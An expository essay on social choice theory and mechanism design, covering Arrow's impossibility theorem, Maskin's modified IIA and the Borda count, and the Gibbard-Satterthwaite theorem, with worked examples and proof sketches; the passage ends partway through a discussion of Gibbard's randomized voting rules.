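# Combining conflicting preferences: what mechanism design can and cannot do about the impossibility theorems of social choice

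## Preferences, values, votes and markets

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can reach one decision when its members want different things. Its questions are old, but its modern form dates from 1950, when the economist Kenneth Arrow published *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. Arrow wrote that a capitalist democracy makes social choices in essentially two ways: people typically vote on political matters and use markets for economic ones. Both methods have to combine many people's wishes, while dictatorship and rule by custom or religious code do not. A dictator can be consistent in the way that any single person can, and Arrow wanted to know whether a procedure that starts from many people's wishes can be consistent in the same sense. Mechanism design, a slightly younger branch of economics, is the study of rules that lead to good outcomes even though the people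 who act under them pursue their own ends.

### Tastes and values

What people want for themselves can differ from what they want for society. In Arrow's model, each person ranks whole *social states*, which are full descriptions of who has which goods, how much work each person does, and how much goes to things like city services, diplomacy and statues. A ranking based only on what the person would consume expresses their *tastes*, while one that also reflects their general standards of fairness, or their wish to stay ahead of the neighbours, expresses their *values*. Someone who believes in equality may have a taste for the state in which they own more, but their values may lead them to rank it below one in which they own less.

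Arrow held that only tastes affect what a market produces. In his example, the pleasure someone takes in a neighbour's well-tended lawn differs only slightly from the pleasure they take in their own, yet it plays no direct part in a free market. He admitted that the line between tastes and values is blurred, and he did not think one could clarify it by declaring some wishes to be nobody else's business. Formally, a landowner's dislike of factory smoke over the garden looks just like their distaste for the religion of people on another continent. Most of us would count the complaint about smoke and ignore the one about religion, but that is itself a value judgement, and Arrow suspected that a fair number of his compatriots would have done the opposite.

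Arrow concluded that a theory of social welfare has to start from people's values, including their opinions about how others should live and be treated. This makes markets an awkward guide to social welfare, because prices respond to the part of people's preferences that he thought secondary. Anyone who proposes to settle public questions with money therefore needs to explain why the amount a person would pay for an outcome should measure how much they think it matters.

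### Three people and three options

Arrow starts with each person's ranking of the options. Each person compares every pair of options, and the comparisons are consistent, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A *profile* lists every person's preferences over the same options.

Three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, must choose one of three options, A, B and C, such as three uses for land they share. Ana ranks the options A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Arrow used the same rankings in 1950, with disarmament, cold war and hot war as his options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) also opens with them.

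Suppose the three vote on the options two at a time. Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer B to C, so B beats C. A person who preferred A to B and B to C would prefer A to C, but Ben and Chloe prefer C to A, so C beats A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle in which every option loses to another, even though each voter's own preferences are consistent.

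The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, in the same essay where he recommended pairwise majority voting. The medieval thinker Ramon Llull had already proposed that method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

Because of the circle, whichever option is left out of the first vote wins. If Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on A against B and then put the winner up against C, they end with C. If they begin with B against C, they end with A, and if they begin with A against C, they end with B. Arrow remarked that deliberative bodies do take proposals in successive pairs, and he thought recent Congresses had shown the phenomenon in a pure form over federal aid to education, where the choices were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to public and parochial schools.

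Majority preferences do not always cycle. When three people each rank three options without ties, there are 216 possible profiles, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. Arrow granted that cycles need not occur, but he objected that we cannot rely on majority voting to determine what a group prefers unless we can rule out the profiles that cause them in advance.

He wanted something more dependable, which he called a *social welfare function*: a rule that turns every profile into a collective ranking of the options. Pairwise majority voting does not qualify, because it turns the profile of Ana, Ben and Chloe into a circle instead of a ranking. Arrow asked for a complete ranking, rather than just a *social choice function*, which turns every profile into one chosen option, because groups choose repeatedly and not every option is available each time. With a ranking, the group can take the highest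 option still available.

The word "every" makes these definitions demanding. Arrow included it because people look for a procedure before they know what everyone's preferences will be. It also makes the number of possible procedures enormous. With three people, three options and no ties, there are 3 to the power 216 possible social choice functions, a number with 104 digits. Condorcet and his successors, including Lewis Carroll, had studied particular voting procedures one by one. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a procedure ought to have and asked which procedures have them. He proved that, with three or more options, no social welfare function has all the properties on a short and modest-looking list.

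### How much people care

Rankings contain only *ordinal* information, which shows which option a person prefers. *Cardinal* information also shows by how much. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each state the most they would pay to have a given option instead of the one they like least.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Chloe | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 11 |

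The totals put B first, A second and C last. They cannot form a circle, because numbers can always be put in order. They also reverse one of the majority decisions. Two people out of three prefer A to B, but Ana prefers it by only 3 and Chloe by only 5, while Ben prefers B by 10.

Economists have long disputed whether these numbers can legitimately be added. Suppose Ben is rich, and a unit of money means half as much to him as it does to the others. To put everyone's satisfaction on one scale, we would have to halve his numbers. This changes neither his ranking nor the size of his preference for B over C relative to his preference for C over A, but the total for B falls from 16 to 11, and A wins with 14. The decision therefore depends on an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. Arrow thought that a person's utility was "a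 psychic magnitude in his mind" and that comparing it with somebody else's, or adding the two, was meaningless. Amartya Sen, who extended Arrow's framework to cardinal information, argued that such comparisons can be justified when a planner is assessing people's welfare, even if they are out of place in counting votes.

Economists who add money values often interpret the total more narrowly, which requires assuming that people have *quasi-linear preferences*. This means that a person's satisfaction equals the money value of the outcome plus the money they hold, so wealth does not change what an outcome is worth to them. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, equates this with the absence of income effects. The assumption is easy to accept for small sums but strained for large ones, where what people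 would pay clearly depends on their wealth.

Under quasi-linear preferences, the totals show whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers. A move from A to B costs Ana 3 and Chloe 5 and gives Ben 10. Ben could pay Ana 4 and Chloe 5.5 and still gain 0.5. All three would prefer B with those payments to A without them, and we can conclude this without comparing one person's well-being with another's. Payments made to or by participants along with the decision are called *transfers*.

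The economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939 that society should make such a change whenever compensation is possible, even if nobody pays it. Arrow mentioned ethical difficulties with this test, and also a formal problem discovered by Tibor Scitovsky, that the test can favour both x over y and y over x. Quasi-linear preferences remove Scitovsky's problem, because each option then has a single fixed total. The ethical difficulty remains, because if the group chooses B and Ben keeps his money, Ana and Chloe are worse off than under A.

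### Finding out what people want

All of this takes the preferences as given. Arrow did so openly, describing his subject as the passage from "known individual tastes" to social decisions. Social choice theory studies what a good collective decision would be if we knew everyone's preferences, while mechanism design studies how to get people to reveal them. Serrano (2003) explains in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* that a rule linking preferences to outcomes can summarize a society's goals, but that it is a further problem to get people to reveal their private information truthfully so that the society reaches those outcomes.

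In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) points out that a government that knew the best choice of public goods could mandate it by law. Governments usually lack that knowledge, and the citizens who have it also have their own objectives.

Simply asking people about their preferences tends to fail. In Maskin's example, an energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. It wants to choose oil if the two care mainly about the present and gas if they care mainly about the future. Alice and Bob know which is the case, but the authority does not. Suppose it asks them both and tosses a coin between oil and gas if their answers differ. Alice prefers gas to oil in either case, so she will always answer "the future". Bob always prefers oil, so he will always answer "the present". The authority therefore tosses the coin every time and picks the right fuel half the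 time.

Chloe has a similar temptation to exaggerate if the group in the running example adopts the option with the highest reported total. Honest reports lead to B, which is worth nothing to her. If she reports that A is worth 8 to her instead of its true value of 5, the total for A rises to 17 and A wins.

Buyers and sellers misreport too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) has an example in which Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher they trade at the midpoint. Erika gains by asking for a little more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only sales that would have gained her almost nothing and gets a better price on the rest. Peter bids a little low for the corresponding reason. If each person's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium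 they trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to Peter than to Erika. When the difference is positive but smaller, no sale happens even though both could have gained from one.

Ballots, auctions and contracts are all *mechanisms*. A mechanism consists of a set of permitted actions for each person and a rule that turns those actions into an outcome. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard 1973) calls this a "game form", meaning a game without the players' utilities. The term fits because the designer chooses the rules without knowing what the players want. In the simplest mechanisms, which economists call direct, each person only reports their preferences. A direct mechanism is *strategy-proof* if reporting one's true preferences is never worse than lying, whatever others report. Choosing the option with the highest reported total is not strategy-proof, as Chloe's lie shows.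 Under quasi-linear preferences, it becomes strategy-proof if the group adds the charges of the pivot mechanism, which make each person pay for the loss that their report causes the others.

By the *revelation principle*, even an elaborate game of bids and counter-offers can achieve nothing in equilibrium that a questionnaire answered honestly cannot. The proof starts with any mechanism in which people have settled into an equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. A direct mechanism can instead ask for each person's preferences and then carry out the action that a person with those preferences took in the original game. If someone could gain by lying to the direct mechanism, they could have gained in the original game by acting as though they had the false preferences, which contradicts the equilibrium. So honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, with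 the same outcome. Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and by 1979 several economists, including Roger Myerson, had independently extended it to people who are unsure of one another's preferences. The direct mechanism may also have other, worse equilibria, which the principle does not rule out. But the principle makes impossibility much easier to prove, because to show that no mechanism can reach a goal in equilibrium, it is enough to show that no direct mechanism can reach it in an equilibrium where everyone tells the truth.

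## The view that no rule yields a coherent collective ranking

Because Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as known, it applies even to a group whose members are perfectly honest. Arrow restated his conditions in 1963, in the second edition of his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the five into which they have since settled:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every profile. With three people and three options there are 2,197 profiles, if people can be indifferent.
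- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

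No rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people faces at least three options. Pairwise majority voting fails only social ordering, as Ana, Ben and Chloe's circle shows. Most rules in use fail IIA instead. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, observes that practically all of them, including plurality voting, meet the other conditions. Under plurality voting, the option with the most first places wins.

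### The proof

In 1950 Arrow set out the proof for two people, here called Ana and Ben, and three options, A, B and C. Suppose that in some profile Ana prefers A to B, Ben prefers B to A, and the group ranks A above B. By IIA, the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how Ana and Ben rank those two options. So the group must rank A above B whenever Ana prefers A and Ben prefers B, wherever either of them puts C.

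Ana's victory then spreads to the other pairs. Let Ana rank the options A, B, C and let Ben rank them B, C, A. The group ranks A above B, because Ana wins that disagreement, and B above C, because both of them do. Since the result has to be a ranking, A must also be above C. But Ben prefers C to A, so Ana has now won a second disagreement, and by IIA she wins it in every profile. Four more profiles cover the remaining pairs:

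| Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking | Ana already wins | Both agree | So the group ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C, A | A above B | B above C | A above C |
| B, A, C | C, B, A | A above C | B above A | B above C |
| B, C, A | C, A, B | B above C | C above A | B above A |
| C, B, A | A, C, B | B above A | C above B | C above A |
| C, A, B | A, B, C | C above A | A above B | C above B |

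Ana therefore wins every disagreement. She also gets her way when Ben is indifferent. Suppose she ranks A, C, B, while Ben puts C first and is indifferent between A and B. The group ranks A above C because Ana wins disagreements, and C above B because both prefer C, so it must rank A above B. This makes Ana a dictator, which the last condition forbids. The same argument with the names swapped rules out a victory for Ben.

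The only remaining possibility is that the group declares a tie whenever the two disagree. Suppose Ana ranks A, B, C and Ben ranks C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so the group ranks A above B. They disagree about B and C, so those tie, which puts A above C. But they also disagree about A and C, so those should tie as well. A cannot be both above C and tied with it, so no rule meets the conditions.

(Arrow did not assume weak Pareto in 1950. He derived it from IIA and two other conditions: that an option never suffers when people raise it in their rankings, and that no collective preference is fixed in advance.)

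With more people, the proof uses *decisive* groups. A group is decisive if it gets its way whenever all its members prefer one option to another and everyone else has the opposite preference. The table still works with a group in Ana's place and everyone else in Ben's, so a group that gets its way on one pair of options gets its way on every pair.

By weak Pareto, everybody together forms a decisive group. Any decisive group with two or more members can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B, as Ana, Ben and Chloe did. The whole group prefers B to C, so B ranks above C. If A also ranks above C, the first part has prevailed alone, because nobody else prefers A to C. If A does not rank above C, B ranks above A, and the second part has prevailed alone, because nobody else prefers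 B to A. Either way, a smaller group is decisive. With a finite number of people, repeated splitting ends in a decisive group of one, and that person is a dictator.

### What Arrow and Riker concluded

Arrow concluded that no method of voting can remove the paradox, including plurality voting and any scheme of proportional representation, "no matter how complicated". He added that the market cannot remove it either, even if consumers are selfish and care only about their own goods. His example divides ten units of each of two goods between two people. One person gets 5 of the first good and 1 of the second, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and the other gets the rest. No division gives either person more of both goods than another division does, so selfishness does not determine how they rank the three. Every combination of rankings remains possible, and the proof still applies. With only one good,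 each person would rank divisions by how much they got, and acceptable rules would exist.

Arrow also restated the theorem in terms of interpersonal comparisons. If we exclude them, he wrote, then every satisfactory rule that works for a wide range of preferences is either dictatorial or fixed in advance. Two of his conditions exclude such comparisons, because a rule that receives only rankings cannot measure how much people care, and IIA stops it from inferring this from where they place other options. Arrow preferred to give up the requirement that a rule work for a wide range of preferences, and to ask which disagreements a society could actually have, rather than allow the comparisons.

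According to an account of the field from the Public Choice Society (2024), economists and political scientists took Arrow to have shown that democracy, understood as majority voting, could not work. The political scientist William Riker gave the best-known version of this view in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982). He argued that if the same voters with the same preferences can produce different winners under different rules or orders of voting, there is no popular will for an election to reveal. He still valued elections as a way for voters to remove officials they disliked.

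The theorem alone does not establish Riker's conclusion. It shows that every rule fails for some profiles, but not how many. When Ana, Ben and Chloe all prefer A to everything else, it would be odd to deny that they have a common will. Riker's argument therefore also needs the premise that failures are frequent in practice, or that we cannot tell when one has happened.

### Does a group need a ranking?

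James Buchanan, one of the founders of public choice theory, thought that Arrow had asked for the wrong thing. Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, held that voting and markets both rest on a "philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility". A person with circular preferences has made some kind of mistake, but Buchanan objected to judging a group's choices by standards that belong to individuals. *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of his later book with Gordon Tullock, begins with the question of whose rationality is at issue. Buchanan also did not think cycles were always bad, because if every majority can lose to another one, none can impose its wishes permanently, and the group can try an option and replace it later.

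This answers Arrow's claim about markets fairly well. A market produces an outcome without ranking all the possible ones, and it is not obvious why it should do more. Boettke and Leeson, in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, make a related point about Friedrich Hayek, who thought that markets can serve people with different tastes because markets, unlike central planning, do not require agreement on a common scale of values. On this view, inconsistent voting does little harm, provided that democracies vote only on matters where nearly everyone agrees. This is not much help to Ana, Ben and Chloe, who share one piece of land and must choose a use for it.

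Arrow replied to Buchanan in 1963 with a more practical argument for social ordering. With a consistent ranking, the final choice does not depend on the path the group takes to it. Without one, whoever sets the order of the votes may be able to decide the winner, as we saw with Ana, Ben and Chloe. This argument does not require society to have a mind. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, says Arrow never believed society has preferences and saw the ranking as a contingency plan in case the first choice was unavailable.

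Charles Plott showed in 1973 that path independence does not require a full ranking. It is enough for strict preferences to be consistent. Ties need not be, so A may tie with B and B with C even though A is above C. Sen had already found a rule that meets this weaker requirement together with Arrow's other conditions. But Gibbard proved that all such rules are oligarchies, in which some set of people gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can veto any collective preference that goes against their own. If Ana, Ben and Chloe are all oligarchs, the group prefers one option to another only when all three do, and their three options tie. This protects each of them but does not choose among the options, so I would not count it as much of an escape.

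### Which options are irrelevant?

The proof uses IIA at every step to carry a result from one profile to another, so much of the debate has been about whether to accept IIA. Arrow's best-known argument for it concerns a candidate who dies after the voters have handed in their ranked lists. He argued that the group should cross the dead candidate off every list and count what remains, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day.

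He illustrated this with a method that clubs often use, now usually called the *Borda count* after Jean-Charles de Borda, who described it in 1781. With four candidates, each voter gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, 2 to their third and 1 to their last. Suppose two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Then x wins with 10 points, ahead of z with 8, y with 7 and w with 5. If y, whom all three voters rank below x, drops out and voters give the remaining candidates 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie at 7.

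The example does not quite fit IIA. IIA compares profiles in which people have different preferences, but when y dies, only the available options change. A group that had already ranked all four candidates could strike out y and keep x as the winner. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused IIA with another condition, though Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later took the opposite view. But the Borda count does also violate IIA. If the first two voters move y below z, x and z tie at 10 points each, although nobody has changed their mind about x and z.

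Arrow had two further arguments. One was that society can observe people's preferences among available options but not among unavailable ones. The other was moral. Suppose everyone agrees on a fair division of bread and wine, in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread, and then all the wine is lost. Arrow did not think the wine-lovers should get extra bread to compensate, because tastes for unattainable things should not affect how we divide attainable ones. He described this as a value judgment that was valid "to me at least".

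Neither argument applies when a third option is available. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objected in 2003 that Arrow's defence shifts between two meanings of "irrelevant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the US presidential election of 2000. Whether voters preferred Abraham Lincoln to George Washington had no bearing on the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore. But IIA also excludes voters' views of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, and their preferences about him were as easy to observe as any others.

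The economist Ian Little had made a more sweeping objection in 1952. He argued that if people's tastes change, we may expect a new collective ranking, but it need not resemble the old one in any particular way. This position blocks Arrow's proof at its first step. It also leaves a group with no protection against a rule that treats similar profiles very differently, so most people who reject IIA have looked for a weaker condition to replace it.

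### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin argues that the compelling reason for IIA is that it prevents spoilers. In his example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third, 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins a plurality vote with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. If Rubio's supporters moved him to the bottom of their lists, Kasich would have 60% of the first places, and almost any rule would put him ahead of Trump. Any such rule that satisfies IIA must also put Kasich ahead of Trump in the original election, because no voter has changed how they rank Kasich relative to Trump.

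Maskin argues that a weaker condition is enough to prevent this. Take two options, x and y, and two profiles. *Modified IIA* requires the group to rank x and y the same way in both profiles if

1. each person ranks x and y the same way in both, and
2. each person ranks the same number of other options between x and y in both.

The first clause alone would be IIA. The second lets a rule partly account for how much people care. Someone who ranks the options x, z, y probably sees a bigger difference between x and y than someone who ranks them x, y, z. Maskin proves that this holds on average for an observer with no prior reason to distinguish the three options. The inference can still be wrong about a particular person, who may find all three nearly equal. In the primary example, Rubio's supporters never place him between Kasich and Trump, so modified IIA still protects Kasich.

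Maskin combines this with unrestricted domain and three conditions that Kenneth May used in 1952 to single out majority rule for two options. Anonymity requires the rule to treat all voters alike, and neutrality requires the same for options. Positive responsiveness means that if an option rises against another in someone's ranking, it cannot fall against it in the group's, and any tie between them breaks in its favor. Maskin also requires ranking consistency, which means that if separate parts of the population would each arrive at the same ranking, without ties, the option at the top of that ranking must also come top for the whole population. A continuity condition rules out isolated jumps. The Borda count is the only rule that meets all these conditions.

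The central idea of the proof is to rename A as B, B as C and C as A in the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ana's ranking turns into Ben's, Ben's into Chloe's and Chloe's into Ana's, so by anonymity the collective ranking must stay the same. If the group ranked A above B, neutrality would require it to rank B above C, and a second renaming would put C above A. These rankings would form a circle, so A and B must tie.

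In a large population where everyone has one of these three rankings, people who agree with Ana or Chloe put A one place above B, while those who agree with Ben put B two places above A. Under modified IIA and anonymity, the collective ranking of A and B depends only on the sizes of these two groups. Since A and B tie when two-thirds of people prefer A, positive responsiveness requires that A beat B when its support is above two-thirds and lose when it is below. The Borda count gives this result because two people who put A one place ahead cancel one person who puts B two places ahead.

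So A can lose to B even though 65% of people prefer A. Maskin gives an example in which the loser is the first choice of a majority. Suppose 45% of voters rank three candidates x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. For every hundred voters, x gets 245 points, y 210 and z 145. If the 45% instead rank them x, y, z, then y beats x by 255 points to 245. Every voter still ranks x and y in the same order, and z comes last both times.

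If z had not stood, y would have beaten x by 55 to 45, so most people would call z a spoiler. Maskin's narrower definition covers only candidates who change the result by moving from the bottom of everyone's list to the top of some voters' lists, so it excludes z, who is nobody's first choice. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) includes a stricter condition, near immunity to spoilers, which the Borda count fails even with three options. The effect grows with the number of candidates: with ten, one voter who puts B first and A last outweighs eight who put A immediately above B. The Borda count also rewards voters who insincerely put a strong rival last.

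The Borda count makes an interpersonal comparison too, since one place in a ranking counts the same for everybody. Maskin points out that none of his conditions mentions such comparisons, but that they follow from the conditions together. His result therefore fits Arrow's restatement of the theorem, that a rule becomes possible once some comparison is allowed. Places in a ranking may not be a good unit for that comparison, however. In the earlier example, Ana would pay 6 to have B instead of C, and Chloe would pay only 2 to have C instead of A. The Borda count gives these preferences equal weight, and the three options tie even though their money totals are 14, 16 and 11.

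Later work suggests that modified IIA restricts the choice of rule even more than Maskin's result showed. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by requiring that the rule not be too sensitive to small changes in preferences. Ranking consistency matters when there are exactly three options, because *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs other rules that satisfy modified IIA, May's conditions and weak Pareto. It is unnecessary with four or more options. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves that, in this case, the only rules for a finite electorate that satisfy unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality are the Borda count, its exact reverse and the rule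 that always declares a tie. Weak Pareto eliminates the last two.

Anyone who accepts modified IIA is therefore more or less committed to the Borda count, but there are other ways to weaken Arrow's condition. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes one called Coherent IIA. Together with five other conditions, it singles out a method called Split Cycle, which follows majority preferences but disregards the narrowest majority in each circle. Its verdicts never form a circle, but they do not always produce a complete ranking. In Maskin's election the majority preferences form no circle, so Split Cycle elects y, the first choice of 55%. The Borda count elects x, because the other 45% put y last.

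## The view that no rule is safe from strategic voting

The case for the Borda count or Split Cycle assumes that voters submit their true rankings. But voters who know the rule may do better by submitting something else. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe use plurality voting and break ties alphabetically. If each votes for their favourite, every option gets one vote and A, Ben's last choice, wins. If Ben instead votes for C, his second choice, C wins by two votes to one.

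The same lie works under the Borda count. Honest rankings give each option 6 points, and A wins the tie. If Ben instead submits the ranking C, B, A, then C wins with 7 points. In pairwise voting that begins with A against B, Ana gains from lying. If everyone votes honestly, the winner is C, her last choice. If she votes for B in the first round, B advances and beats C.

Ben's lie under plurality voting does not obviously do any harm. Two people out of three prefer C to A, although the money total falls from 14 to 11. The more general problem is that Ben's best vote depends on Ana's. He should vote for C if she votes for A, but for B if she votes for B, because B then wins. The result therefore depends on how voters expect one another to vote as well as on what they want. Riker thought this made elections even harder to interpret, because nobody can infer people's preferences from votes that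 may be insincere.

### From ballots to mechanisms

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that no reasonable voting procedure is immune to strategic voting. Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. Their result, the *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, is that a strategy-proof social choice function is dictatorial if it has at least three possible outcomes and accepts every profile. Dictatorial here means that one fixed person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.

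A possible outcome is an option that wins in at least one profile. With only two possible outcomes, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a vote for the option you like less can only help it win. Ana, Ben and Chloe could prevent strategic voting by removing C in advance, but then C would lose even if all three ranked it first.

Gibbard derived the result about ballots from a broader one about mechanisms. An action is *dominant* for a person if no other action would give them a better outcome, whatever the others do. Suppose a mechanism has at least three possible outcomes, and everyone has a dominant action for every set of preferences they might have. Gibbard proved that such a mechanism has a dictator, who can force any of the possible outcomes by choosing a suitable action.

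The actions can be anything, including grades, points, bids and offers in a negotiation. In approval voting, for example, each person approves as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose Ben expects Chloe to approve only C. If Ana approves only A, Ben has to approve C to stop A from winning an alphabetical tie-break. If Ana approves B and C, Ben has to approve B but not C, so that B ties with C and wins alphabetically. No single ballot is best in both cases. Approving B alone and approving both B and C are each consistent with Ben's true ranking, so he doesn't have to lie, but he still has to guess what Ana will do.

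More detailed ballots therefore do not remove the problem, and they give people more ways to exaggerate, as Chloe did when she overstated the value of A. Markets and bargaining are also mechanisms, and the theorem applies to them if participants could have any possible preferences over the outcomes. That condition often fails when the outcomes include payments, because hardly anyone would rather pay more for the same thing.

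Vlek's slides on the 1973 paper, *Allan Gibbard*, extend the result from ballots to mechanisms using a social choice function that plays everyone's dominant actions for them. By the revelation principle, this function is strategy-proof. It also has the same possible outcomes as the mechanism. Suppose some combination of actions leads to A. If everyone ranks A first and they switch one at a time from those actions to their dominant ones, the outcome stays at A, because otherwise the person switching would have done better with the old action. So the function has at least three possible outcomes and must have a dictator. A similar argument shows that this person can force any outcome in the original mechanism, even if the others do not play their dominant actions.

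### A proof in six profiles

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny 2001) gives a short proof for rankings without ties. The proof assumes that a rule is strategy-proof and that each of A, B and C wins in some profile.

The rule must then be *monotonic*, meaning that if A wins and people change their rankings without moving any option from below A to above it, A still wins. To see why, suppose they change one at a time and one person's change makes B win instead. If the new ranking puts A above B, a person who truly had that ranking would gain by reporting the old one. If the new ranking puts B above A, so did the old one, and a person who truly had the old ranking would gain by reporting the new one. Either way, the rule is not strategy-proof.

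Three things follow from monotonicity:

- An option that everyone ranks first wins. Start from any profile in which it wins, move it to the top of every list and rearrange the rest.
- If everyone prefers C to B, B cannot win. Otherwise B would still win after everyone moved C to the top of their list.
- If A wins and someone swaps A and B where they are next to each other in a ranking, the new winner is A or B. If it were C, C would have won before the swap as well.

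Suppose all three people rank A first and B last, so that A wins. B then moves up one place at a time to the top of Ana's list, then Ben's, then Chloe's. At the end B wins, because everyone ranks it first. The winner can change only when B passes A on somebody's list. Suppose the change happens on Ben's.

| Profile | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A | B has not yet passed A on Ben's list |
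| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B | B has now passed A on Ben's list |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, A, B | B | Everyone compares B with the other options as in profile 2 |
| 4 | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A | Only Ben's swap separates this from profile 3, so A or B wins; if B did, it would also win in profile 1 |
| 5 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B | A | Everyone compares A with the other options as in profile 4 |
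| 6 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, B, A | A | Only Chloe's swap separates this from profile 5, so A or B wins; everyone prefers C to B |

In profile 6, A wins although everybody except Ben ranks it last. Changing profile 6 into any other profile in which Ben ranks A first never lowers A on anyone's list. By monotonicity, A wins in all of those profiles, so Ben can always make A win by ranking it first.

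The same argument works for any option, so each option has someone who can always secure it. This must be the same person for every option, because if Ben could always secure A and Chloe could always secure C, there would be two winners whenever they ranked those options first. Ben is therefore a dictator. With more people, Ana stands for everyone on whose list B moved up before it did on Ben's, and Chloe stands for everyone after him. The argument also holds with more options.

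Indifference between options complicates the picture slightly. Gibbard described a *serial dictatorship*, in which a "prime henchman" chooses among the options that the dictator likes equally well. This rule is strategy-proof, but it gives the second person influence only when the dictator is indifferent.

### How the two theorems are related

Reny prints this proof beside a proof of Arrow's theorem, in two columns. The steps are nearly identical, with IIA in place of monotonicity and the top of the collective ranking in place of the winner. Gibbard's original proof used Arrow's theorem directly, by turning a strategy-proof voting rule into a collective ranking. To compare A with B, we move both to the top of everyone's list, keep each voter's order of the two, and see which one wins. Strategy-proofness ensures that the ranking satisfies IIA, so by Arrow's theorem there is a dictator. Nipkow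 (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, also derived the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's, using proofs that a computer checked line by line. Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò, in *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root of Arrow’s and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems*, trace both results to a single principle.

The theorems nevertheless place different demands on a rule. Arrow required a ranking, while Gibbard and Satterthwaite required only a winner but allowed people to lie. Their theorem assumes neither a group ranking nor IIA, so Buchanan's objection that a group does not need a ranking does not answer it, and neither does Little's or Maskin's objection to IIA. Monotonicity plays much of the role in its proof that IIA plays in Arrow's. The reason for accepting monotonicity is more practical, because somebody has a reason to lie when a rule violates it.

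The theorem establishes little about any particular rule. A rule fails to be strategy-proof if one person could gain by lying in one profile, even if that profile almost never arises or the person would need to know everyone else's vote to exploit it. How often people actually vote strategically is a separate, empirical question.

### Adding chance

One response is to let chance decide part of the result. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn ranked ballots into a probability for each option. He began with two that are strategy-proof. In one, the group draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. In the other, the group draws two options at random and uses the ballots to decide between them by majority. Nobody gains by lying under either rule, because a false ranking can change the result only by replacing the voter's true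 first choice when their ballot is drawn, or by counting their vote for the option they like less when two options are drawn.

Gibbard had hoped to find a sensible strategy-proof voting rule that used chance only to break ties, but he proved that there is none. Every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules that either let only one voter influence the result or restrict the result to a fixed pair of options.

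The proof depends on a strict definition of strategy-proofness. Whether a voter gains from a change in the probabilities depends on how much they like each option, so Gibbard required that lying never raise a voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit their ranking. If a voter ranks the options B, C, A, the order in which they report B and C cannot affect the probability of A. Otherwise, a voter who liked B and C almost equally and hated A would report whichever order made A less likely. More generally, swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot can shift probability only between those two.

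Gibbard then showed that the size of this shift has two parts. One depends only on the voter's own ballot and corresponds to a chance that this voter alone decides. The other depends only on how everyone ranks the two options and corresponds to a chance that the group votes on that pair.

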